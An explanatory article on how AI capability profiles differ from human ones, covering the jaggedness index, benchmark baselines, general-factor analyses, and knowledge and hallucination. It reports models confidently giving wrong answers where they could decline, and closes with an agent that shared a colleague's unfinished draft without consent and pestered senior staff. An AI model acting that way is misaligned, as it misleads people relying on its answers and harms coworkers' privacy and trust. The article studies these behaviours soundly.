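# How AI skill profiles differ from human ones: broad knowledge, fast coding and weaker performance on long tasks

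## What an uneven skill profile is

A capability profile is an AI system's scores across many skills, kept separate instead of averaged into one number. People's profiles tend to be fairly level. For example, a colleague who writes clear reports and handles statistics well can usually read a train timetable. AI systems have greater strengths and stranger weaknesses. Metz (2026) gives two examples in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, a New York Times article from April. In the summer of 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. A few months later, Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, asked several chatbots whether he should walk or drive to a repair shop 50 metres away. They told him to walk, even though he had said he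 needed to take his car there.

Few adults could match the first performance, but almost all would answer the second question correctly. This mismatch is called jaggedness, the degree to which a system's strengths and weaknesses differ from people's. A pocket calculator's abilities are also very uneven, but this doesn't puzzle people because they don't expect a machine that does arithmetic to have other skills. A chatbot's unevenness is more surprising because it writes fluently, and people who write fluently usually have a good deal of common sense.

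### The basic terms

Most of these systems are large language models, neural networks that process and produce text. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units, loosely inspired by the brain, with adjustable connection strengths between them. Developers start building a language model with pre-training, which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. They give the network a stretch of text with the last word missing. The network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and a separate program adjusts the connection strengths to make the real next word more probable. The developers repeat this over web pages, books and video transcripts, far more text than anybody could read in a lifetime.

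Human workers then pick the best of several responses, and the developers train the model on those choices. The developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts thousands of problems and the training strengthens whatever led to a reward. In mathematics and programming, software can assign the reward by checking whether an answer is right or whether code passes its tests. Metz notes that the method works less well in creative writing, philosophy and even some of the sciences, where quality is harder to define. Part of the unevenness therefore comes from the training methods, which let developers train some skills much more easily than others.

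A model on its own only turns text into more text. To make an agent, developers run the model in a loop in which it acts through tools, receives the result and acts again. The software that gives the model observations, carries out its actions and stores its notes is called the harness. An agent's test score therefore depends on both the model and the harness. The model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. Anything that drops out of the window is lost to the model unless the harness has kept a note of it.

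Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items meant to represent a capability. GSM8K, for example, contains more than eight thousand primary-school word problems. Researchers compare a system's score with a human baseline, the performance of a stated group of people such as average adults or experts. A claim that a system is "better than humans" means little unless the reader knows which group was used. The olympiad comparison is with the world's strongest teenage competitors, while the repair shop comparison is with anyone who has owned a car.

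### Why one ability predicts another in people

Employers often interview people with good history degrees for jobs unrelated to history, because people who do well in one intellectual subject tend to do well in others. Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a single general factor, *g*, underlies this pattern. In human samples, *g* typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in test scores, according to Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). The usual explanations are that people use the same memory and attention in every subject, and that their schooling and health affect how well they do in all of them. Psychologists still argue over how much each contributes.

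Using an exam score to predict job performance relies on a fact about people, and on assumptions that usually go unstated because they seem obvious. For example, someone who passes a bar exam has presumably understood a fair amount of law, because a person can't memorise a whole library. The Yale Review essay points out that this assumption may not hold for a language model, so a test that predicts how well people will do may not predict how well a model will.

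However, scores also correlate across AI models, and more strongly than they do across people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compared 19 models on five benchmarks of mathematics, coding and general and scientific knowledge, and found that a single component explained 90% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac had earlier found 66%. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) instead found three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Correlations between tests are still usually positive, and a review of such work, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), gives averages of 0.56 in one study and 0.73 in another.

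These correlations mostly don't justify the employer's inference. They compare models with one another, and a strong model tends to beat a weak one at everything, but they don't establish the *level* of each skill. Suppose people get the same score on a practical test as on a written exam, while models score 40 points lower on the practical test than on the exam. The two scores would be perfectly correlated within each group, but a manager who saw a model score 80 on the exam and expected 80 on the practical test, as for a person, would be wrong by 40 points.

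The tests also resemble each other, since benchmarks like those in the 2026 study are short written questions with checkable answers. Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor "artificial general intelligence" because that claim would need spatial tests as well as verbal ones. A high general score is decent evidence that a model will beat lower-scoring models on another test of the same kind, but poor evidence of how it will do at a kind of work that none of the tests sampled.

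### From Moravec's paradox to "jagged intelligence"

The idea predates chatbots. Its classic statement is in *Mind Children*, where the robotics researcher Hans Moravec (1988) observed that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. He attributed this to evolution. Seeing and moving draw on about a billion years of refinement, so people do them superbly and without noticing. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and it feels hard because people are still bad at it. A machine won't necessarily have the same difficulty.

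Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, disputes nearly all of this in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox by taking a sample of tasks and plotting their difficulty for people against their difficulty for machines. Many tasks are easy for both, such as playing noughts and crosses or judging how bright an image is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading an undeciphered script. Researchers find these tasks boring or hopeless and discuss the others, so what is hard for people seems easy for machines, and vice versa. Recognising objects in images was a standard example of a task hard for computers until a breakthrough around 2012. Narayanan thinks five or six decades of evidence show instead that a skill such as reasoning can be easy for AI in a closed domain with fixed rules, such as chess,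 and hard in an open one, such as law.

The objection seriously weakens the paradox as a law for predicting what machines will learn next. Still, enough tasks are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse, that human difficulty is an unreliable guide to how hard any particular task will be for a machine. The objection also applies to the repair-shop question. People share such blunders because they are funny, but not the thousands of dull questions that the same chatbots got right. A serious jaggedness index would need tasks that weren't chosen for being funny.

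The word "jagged" comes from a business-school experiment reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which used it for the boundary between tasks that AI does easily and tasks that look about as difficult but are beyond its ability. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, introduced "jagged intelligence" in a social-media post on 25 July 2024. He wanted a name for models that solve complex mathematical problems but also claim that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Three minutes later Ethan Mollick, one of the experimenters, replied with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it; the exchange is reproduced in *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. Karpathy contrasted the models with human brains, in which, as Metz quotes him, knowledge and problem-solving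 skills "are all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood.

### The consultant experiment of 2023

The experiment is still the best-known evidence for the jagged frontier. The researchers recruited 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's individual-contributor consultants. All of them first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each one to work with no AI, with GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model at the time), or with GPT-4 after a short course on prompting it.

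In one arm, 385 people worked through 18 linked tasks about launching a new shoe, such as generating ideas, segmenting the market and drafting a press release. The researchers had chosen work that GPT-4 could do well. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks (roughly 92% against 82%) and worked 25.1% faster. Graders rated their answers more than 40% better. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), the later version in the journal *Organization Science*, used three graders for each answer instead of two and reports a smaller gain in quality, of about 32%.

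The other 373 consultants had to tell a fictional chief executive which of the company's brands had the most room to grow. They received a spreadsheet that looked complete, and interview notes containing details that changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 70.6% of those given GPT-4 alone and 60% of those given GPT-4 and the prompting course, although the gap between the two AI groups is statistically weak. On average, the AI groups scored 19 percentage points lower, a relative drop of about 23%, so the journal abstract's "19% less likely" is incorrect. Graders who did not know the correct answer rated the AI-assisted recommendations as more coherent and persuasive, even when they were wrong.

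The study showed that a task outside the frontier can sit inside an ordinary consulting job, and that skilled people working in their own field, with bonuses at stake, do not reliably notice it. These numbers don't measure how often AI fails, because the study included only one such task, which the researchers built and pretested so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. They also describe consultants using a model, not the model alone. The model was GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023, so the figures are now out of date.

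### Long, unfamiliar, loosely specified, real-time

Accounts of what AI does badly often treat several different things as one. "Complex real-world tasks" might mean tasks that take weeks, tasks unlike anything in the training data, or tasks where nobody has said what a good result looks like. Four properties are worth distinguishing, each of which can occur without the others.

| Property | Meaning | A task with this property alone |
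|---|---|---|
| Long | Many dependent steps, so that early choices affect much later ones | Translating a large program into another common programming language, with a full set of tests to pass |
| Unfamiliar | Little in past training or experience resembles it | A two-minute puzzle with newly invented but fully stated rules |
| Loosely specified | The goal, the materials or the test of success is missing or vague | "Make this paragraph better" |
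| Real-time | The situation changes while one is deciding | Returning a serve in table tennis |

A video game can have all four properties. A new player may face forty hours of play, unfamiliar physics, no clear statement of what counts as progress, and enemies that keep moving. If an AI system does badly, the tester can't tell why from the score alone and has to remove the properties one at a time, for instance by pausing the game between moves or supplying the rules in writing.

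The list is also incomplete. Chatbots got both the repair-shop question and the comparison of 9.11 with 9.9 wrong, even though these questions are short, familiar, clearly worded and not urgent.

### A profile with a date on it

Metz reports that many of the weaknesses Karpathy and others listed in 2024 and early 2025 are gone, and the economist Alex Imas told him that "the valleys in the technology are closing". In the same article, Metz wrote that leading systems could not master ARC-AGI-3, a new test made of game-like puzzles without instructions, but that stopped being true within the year. Dell'Acqua and colleagues now write that any given task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out.

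The Yale Review essay, by contrast, argues that the unhumanlike failures have not gone away as the systems have progressed. Its best example comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. The answer is 190, because the small kiwis still count. In 2025, all the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on such variations than on the original problems.

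These two accounts are partly compatible, because developers can fix each known failure while users keep finding new ones of the same general type. The disagreement is over whether there are fewer and fewer such failures left to find. Counting fixed examples can't settle this, since well-known failures are the ones developers are likely to fix. Testing new models on new variations gives better evidence.

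Mollick, quoted in Willison (2024), suggested keeping an "impossibility list" of things that AI definitely cannot do but almost can, and retesting every item when a new model appears. His example in July 2024 was creating a satisfying puzzle or mystery. That example may now be out of date and would need retesting before anyone relied on it.

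## How a profile is measured against people

A list of known failures can't show how uneven a model is overall, or whether its successor is any less uneven. Measuring that requires a common scale for different skills, because 13 points in a mathematics contest can't be compared directly with 41% on a set of puzzles. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, by Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), proposes using people as the scale. Its method is to estimate how unusual each of a model's scores would be for a person, then measure how much that rarity varies from skill to skill.

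### The jaggedness index

The tester first chooses which skills to compare. One option is a list of mental abilities such as memory and reasoning. Psychologists' lists have ten to twenty headings, few enough to fit on a chart, but a model that does well under a heading may not do well at practical work. Practical skills such as coding are easier for a user to interpret, but there are too many to compare them all. Morris and colleagues mention an American list of 232 work activities and a European one of about 14,000 skills. The tester therefore has to pick a few and will struggle to justify the choice.

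For each test, the tester then needs the average human score, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, which is roughly how far a typical person's score lies from that average. The model's score x becomes a z-score:

z = (x − μ) / σ

A z of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the human average, and a z of −1 means that it is one below. On some tasks, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers, a computer's z-score would be so enormous that it would swamp all the others. The tester therefore sets a limit, such as 3, and counts anything above 3 as 3 and anything below −3 as −3. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the N clipped z-scores around their own average, z̄:

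J = √[ Σ(z − z̄)² / N ]

J is 0, meaning the profile is perfectly smooth, if the model is equally far above people, or equally far below them, at every skill. J reaches its maximum, which equals the limit, when half the skills are at the top limit and half at the bottom one.

Morris and colleagues use two tests as an example. AIME 2025 is a fifteen-question American mathematics contest for secondary-school students. The human average is 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. The human average is 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. The last row below adds a hypothetical model with full marks on both tests.

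| Model | AIME 2025 | z | ARC-AGI-1 | z | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |
| Full marks on both | 15 | 2.50 | 100% | 1.57 | 2.04 | 0.47 |

With two tests, J is half the gap between the z-scores. Gemini 3 Pro scores higher than its predecessor on both tests, and its profile is also smoother because it gained far more on the puzzles than on the other test. Morris and colleagues use these numbers to illustrate the method and don't endorse either test.

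### Whose average, and which tests

The two human averages describe different groups. Students qualify for AIME by doing well in an earlier contest. The puzzle average comes from *H-ARC* (LeGris and Vong, 2024), which tested 1,729 people on the puzzles without requiring them to qualify. So the table compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with strong young mathematicians on AIME and with ordinary adults on the puzzles.

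This affects J a lot. Suppose ordinary adults averaged 1 point on AIME, with a standard deviation of 1.5. These numbers are invented, but probably not absurd. Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score would be about 8, which the limit cuts to 3. With no change to either model, J would rise from 1.50 to 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.91 to 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro.

Uncertainty about the puzzle average matters less. LeGris and Vong put the true average between 55.9% and 68.9%, which would make J for Gemini 2.5 Pro between 1.32 and 1.61. The drop in J from one Gemini model to the next stays at about 0.6 across that range, because a different human average moves both models' z-scores by the same amount.

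J also depends on how many tests of each kind the tester includes. If someone added two mathematics tests on which Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same z-score as on AIME, its J would fall from 1.50 to 1.30, only because the puzzles would be one test in four instead of one in two.

Morris and colleagues use group averages as the baseline because, they acknowledge, people are uneven too. A single person therefore doesn't have a J of 0. Suppose the two tests correlate at 0.5 among people and the scores follow a bell curve. A person picked at random would then have a J of about 0.4 on average. On those assumptions, Gemini 3 Pro's J of 0.91 would be only a bit odd for a person, since roughly one in 14 people would be at least as uneven. Gemini 2.5 Pro's J of 1.50 would be very strange, matched or exceeded by fewer than one in 300. It would help if anyone publishing a J for a model also published the J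 of a few hundred real people.

### When a test runs out of room

A model with full marks on both tests has a J of 0.47, and it keeps that value however much better it becomes at mathematics or puzzles. A model that can only just solve the hardest AIME question and one that can prove new theorems would both have a z-score of 2.50. J could therefore fall from one generation of models to the next while the real gap between their skills was growing.

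The remaining 0.47 also comes from how the human scores are distributed, not from the model. Full marks on AIME are 2.50 standard deviations above the average contest entrant, but full marks on the puzzles are only 1.57 above the average solver, so a model with full marks on both gets two different z-scores. A model with full marks on the puzzles would have a J of 0 if it scored about 11.7 on AIME, and each further question it got right would make it more jagged by this measure.

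This ceiling may account for some of the fall in J from 1.50 to 0.91. Gemini 2.5 Pro could gain at most another 0.51 standard deviations on AIME, against 2.59 on the puzzles, so almost any much better successor would have had a lower J. Still, the improvement on the puzzles was real, because the score rose from well below the human average to above it, and 75% isn't close to the ceiling. It is fair to conclude that the models became smoother on these two tests, but much less certain that mathematics and visual reasoning in general came closer together.

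People also reach the puzzle test's ceiling. A bell curve with the test's average and standard deviation would put about 6% of people above 100%, which is impossible. So the 16% is only approximate when Morris and colleagues convert a z of −1.02 into the bottom 16% of people.

Harder tests would give models more room to improve their scores, but if nearly everyone scores zero, the human standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it turns even a modest score into a huge z-score. A good test for this purpose needs some questions that ordinary people can answer and some that hardly anyone can.

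### Scoring by human cognitive ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures this with ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists derived that theory from more than a century of studies of how scores on different mental tests correlate.

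| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The scheme is most useful where it divides each ability into narrower ones, because the narrower scores give a developer clues about what to fix, which a J of 1.50 does not. GPT-5 earned 7 points for reasoning because it lost two of the four points for induction and the single point for working out an unstated rule from feedback. Both models earned all the speed points for reading, writing and arithmetic, but none for the other seven kinds of speed, such as reaction time and mouse control.

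The points stop at the level of a well-educated adult, so the scheme shows a model's weaknesses much better than its strengths. GPT-5 may know more facts than any person alive, but it gets 9 out of 10 for knowledge because it lost a point on culture. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can also hide serious weaknesses, since a system could score 90% and still be crippled by an inability to store new memories. They recommend publishing the whole profile, and they admit that weighting the abilities equally is only one reasonable choice.

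The total score doubled from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but the profile became less even, with the standard deviation of the ten scores rising from 2.7 points to 3.1. The two Gemini models showed the opposite change, though the comparison is loose because the models and skills are different. Four of GPT-4's scores were also zero, the lowest possible, so its profile may have been more uneven than the scores indicate.

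Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and let graders choose the best available tests. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the exact questions, but two graders can give the same model different scores.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, addresses the human side of the comparison more directly. It lists ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. It recommends private test questions and independent auditors. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions and tools. The system's score for each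 faculty would be the percentage of those people it outperforms.

Using the same group of people for every comparison would remove the mismatch between contest entrants and ordinary adults, and reporting the percentage of people a system beats doesn't require assuming that scores follow a bell curve. But a system that beats everyone in the sample gets the same result whether it wins narrowly or by a wide margin. The scheme is also mostly a plan so far. The profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

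The two papers also disagree about tools. If a model has an unreliable memory for facts but can search the web, Hendrycks and colleagues call the search a "capability contortion", meaning a strength that covers for a weakness without fixing it. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, search included, because they care about what it can accomplish, not how. They concede that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on its harness, which is awkward because we don't think people become more intelligent when they are given a calculator. Testing the whole system makes more sense for someone deciding whether to use it as it comes, but the Hendrycks approach is better for predicting what will happen when the search tool is down or the facts aren't online.

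### Placing people and models on several axes

Burnell and colleagues mention a more sophisticated way to turn test results into abilities, called item response theory. It estimates the abilities of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests at the same time, from the pattern of who did well on what. In the multidimensional version, each test-taker has several abilities and each test gives each ability its own weight. With two abilities, the formula is:

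expected score = S(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the test-taker's abilities, a₁ and a₂ are the test's weights, b is its difficulty, and S is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

In an invented example, a person has an ability of 0 in knowledge and 1 in puzzles, and a model has 2 in knowledge and 0 in puzzles. On a knowledge test with a weight of 2 and a difficulty of 2, the formula gives the model 88% and the person 12%. On a puzzle test with a weight of 2 and a difficulty of 1, it gives the person 73% and the model 27%. No single scale of ability could produce both results, because it would have to rank the model both above and below the person. Real models need more than one axis for the same reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro would surely beat ordinary adults at AIME, but it scored lower than they did on ARC-AGI-1.

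The S-shaped curve also helps when scores are close to the maximum. It is nearly flat at the top, so an improvement from 95% to 98% represents as much extra ability as one from 50% to 72%. A perfect score still only places ability above some level, and only harder tests can give a more precise estimate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also estimates difficulty from overlapping results for its one-dimensional Epoch Capabilities Index. The index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and has no maximum.

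Using several axes is difficult mainly because data is scarce. Most models have scores on only a few of the available tests, and most groups of people have scores on even fewer, so very different sets of axes can fit the same scores equally well. The statistician has to add assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as average adults at everything. People's positions on the chart then depend partly on those assumptions.

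The formula also lets one ability make up for another. On a test that gives both abilities a weight of 1 and has a difficulty of 1, the invented model gets 73% and the person 50%, even though the model is worse at puzzles. That may be fine for an exam with a mixture of questions, but it poorly describes work that needs both abilities at once. A lawyer, for example, has to know the case law and also follow what a client is saying.

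### The case for a single general factor

A single number may be enough to compare models with each other. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* argues this from the data behind its index, which combines 39 benchmarks. One number predicts a model's individual scores well, and it would predict them badly if the benchmarks measured unrelated skills.

The analysis then uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum that captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. The first sum, or component, accounts for about half the variation and has positive weights on all the benchmarks. The second is barely distinguishable from noise. Models that score high on it tend to be good at operating computers and bad at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called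 "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

Other analyses also find a strong general factor. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Correlations are only slightly lower between categories, such as mathematics and coding, than within them. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

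Some of this strength comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI's data for one benchmark cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* therefore splits the models by release date. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers had begun training models to reason at length before answering. This drop is suggestive at best, because with four models the first component has to explain at least a third of the variance whatever the scores are.

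Ceiling effects are also a problem here, because once all the leading models score above 90% on a benchmark, their scores vary too little to reveal either a general factor or a specialised one.

The reason the general factor exists is also unclear. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

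The difference matters to anyone with an unusual task. Next year's model will probably be better at that task in the deep world, but in the contingent world it may not be unless someone has trained it on something similar. Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on a very unusual benchmark follow the general factor, but outsiders don't know what was in a model's training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it.

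### Why a shared factor can hide a shared difference from people

Even strong correlations among models don't determine how good the models are at each skill. Principal component analysis begins by subtracting the models' average score on each test, which removes any strength or weakness they all share.

Suppose three models score 30, 50 and 70 on a puzzle test and 70, 80 and 90 on a science test. One factor explains all the differences between them, because a model that scores higher on one test also scores higher on the other. Suppose also that people average 70 on the puzzles and 40 on the science, with a standard deviation of 20 on each. The models' z-scores are then −2, −1 and 0 for puzzles and 1.5, 2 and 2.5 for science, so their J values are 1.75, 1.50 and 1.25. All three are very jagged in the same direction, but comparing the models only with each other can't reveal this. Real models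 may well share quirks like this, because developers build them from similar networks and train them on overlapping text.

Haznitrama and colleagues looked for such differences by giving ten models, mostly from 2025, and a small group of people three tests that psychologists use on patients. In one, the test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid boxes already known to be empty. People struggled to remember where they had looked, but scored almost perfectly once they had a record of their moves. The models always had the full record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that contained no information beyond what was in the picture.

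A test of abstract patterns showed a similar reversal. In earlier research, people got about 81% right with pictures and about 44% with symbols in text. The models did better with text than with pictures. The researchers also compared which versions of the tests were hardest for people and for each model. The correlation between two people was typically about 0.79. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar correlations with people, at 0.72 and 0.79, but for the other eight models the correlation was near zero or negative.

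The models' average scores on these tests still had a correlation of 0.86 with their averages on standard benchmarks. The general factor was a good guide to which model would do best, but not to where a given model would fail. The human group had only eleven people, and nine for the text patterns, so the exact correlations aren't very reliable. Still, Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the eight models that didn't match people and Gemini 3 Pro was one of the two that did, which is the same direction of change as in the jaggedness index.

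## Breadth of knowledge

GPT-4's highest score in the ten-part profile by Hendrycks and colleagues was for general knowledge. Models acquired broad knowledge early because pre-training produces it directly and also explains many of its gaps.

### How predicting text stores facts

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou." Once the network has predicted the word after "is", the training program calculates a penalty:

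penalty = −log p

Here p is the probability the network gave the actual next word. The penalty is 4.6 if p was 0.01, 0.7 if it was 0.5, and almost nothing if it was 0.99. The program calculates how each connection strength, or weight, affected the penalty, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. The upward push on the correct word's score is proportional to 1 − p, so it is large when the network was badly wrong and shrinks as the network learns.

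The network can use grammar to predict that a place name is probably coming. To predict the right one, its weights have to link Burkina Faso with Ouagadougou. This fact appears in different words in news reports, encyclopaedias and quizzes. Adjustments to the weights that help with all these wordings add up, while those that suit only one sentence tend to cancel out. The resulting link usually works for new wordings too.

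Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for such links. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* describes how they scrambled a model's internal representation of a name so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original values one place at a time. Restoring the middle layers at the last word of the name was the most effective way to recover the answer. By changing weights in one of those layers, they could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even in sentences with new wording. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that changing other layers often works just as well, so we shouldn't assume that each fact is stored in its own single place.

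AI models have broad knowledge because they are trained on so much text. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for fifty years would get through about 2.2 billion words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is roughly five thousand times as much text. One training run can also cover both tax law and chemistry, while a person who spends a decade on tax law can't spend those years on chemistry.

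Training moves a model's weights towards a rare fact fewer times than towards a common one. If a fact appears in one document, the weights move towards it once or a few times, and training on everything else can undo the change. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) found that BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when around ten training documents were relevant to the question, and more than 55% when around 10,000 were.

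The network learns the form of a rare fact much sooner than the fact itself. After training on millions of biographies, it predicts that a date follows "was born on", whether or not it has stored that person's birthday. No pattern connects names with birthdays, so a model that hasn't stored a birthday can't work it out. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive a rough lower limit on the resulting errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

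### Tests written by experts

GPQA, which Rein, Hou and colleagues introduced in 2023, consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who had or were studying for doctorates in those subjects. Skilled people from other fields got only 34% right, despite having web access and spending an average of over half an hour per question. Random guessing would get 25%. The 198 hardest and most reliable questions make up GPQA Diamond. Experts with doctorates whom OpenAI recruited in 2024 scored about 70% on this subset. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scores 96%, according to the company.

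The experts only answered questions in their own fields, while the model answered all of them. If a physicist got 70% on physics and 34% on the other two sciences, her total on a test divided equally among the three would be 46%. This is a rough estimate because it mixes figures from two versions of the test. The model scored 26 points higher than the specialists in their own subjects, and would score perhaps 50 points higher than any one of them on the whole test. People usually mean the second gap when they say a system knows more than any person.

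However, the questions have been public since 2023, and some may have appeared in the models' training text. A score of 96% also leaves little room to tell the best models apart.

Humanity's Last Exam, which Phan, Gatti and colleagues published in 2025, was meant to be a harder test. Nearly a thousand contributors wrote its 2,500 questions, which cover more than a hundred subjects. The organisers accepted only questions that the leading models of the time had failed, and the first models they tested scored below 10%. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61.4% on the text-only questions.

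This exam has no proper human baseline. Each question's author could presumably answer it, but no individual could answer more than a small part of the exam. The selection process also excluded questions that the models could answer, so their early scores understated their general knowledge. Some of the official answers are wrong, so a model with perfect knowledge wouldn't get full marks, though nobody knows exactly what it would score. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers in chemistry and biology.

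### Wrong answers and refusals

An exam that counts only right answers gives a confident mistake and an admission of ignorance the same score, although they are very different to someone relying on the answer. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, counts them separately. OpenAI published these results for two of its smaller reasoning models in 2025, in a post accompanying the paper by Kalai and colleagues.

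| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than the newer model. But when it gave an answer, it was right only 24% of the time, compared with 46% for the newer model. Both figures are low, though OpenAI chose the questions to be difficult and the models had no web search.

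Kalai and colleagues blame the scoring of tests for part of the problem. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right gains on average by guessing if:

p > c / (1 + c)

When a test doesn't penalize mistakes, any guess is worth making. With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 9 points, only if it is more than 90% likely. Most benchmarks have no penalty, so developers who want high scores have a reason to train models to guess. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty in the test's instructions.

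To follow such instructions well, a model has to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The first models tested on Humanity's Last Exam were very badly calibrated, typically reporting high confidence in wrong answers.

Knowing more doesn't automatically stop a model from giving wrong answers when it doesn't know the right one. On AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions published in November 2025 by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy at the time, 53%. Of the questions it failed to get right, it answered 88% wrongly, or about 41% of the whole test, and declined or only partly answered the rest. A human expert who didn't know would more often say so, which is why a manager used to working with experts can easily trust a model's answer too much. These results are from 2025, so anyone choosing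 a system now would need the same separate counts of right, wrong and declined answers for current models.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Web search helps with rare facts, but only if somebody has published them. A firm's own practices usually aren't in the training text or on the web. Some are in private documents, which the firm can give to the model. Others exist only as habits, such as telling a particular manager about a change before putting it in an email.

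In his newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick describes how researchers at Google placed an AI agent on more than 20 real teams for five months. The agent did a lot of useful work. But when somebody casually asked how a poster was going, it posted a link to the unfinished draft, which the draft's owner hadn't wanted anyone to see. It also contacted senior people about minor problems. A new human employee wouldn't know the team's habits either, but would probably hesitate to share a colleague's draft, because most people have seen what happens when someone does.

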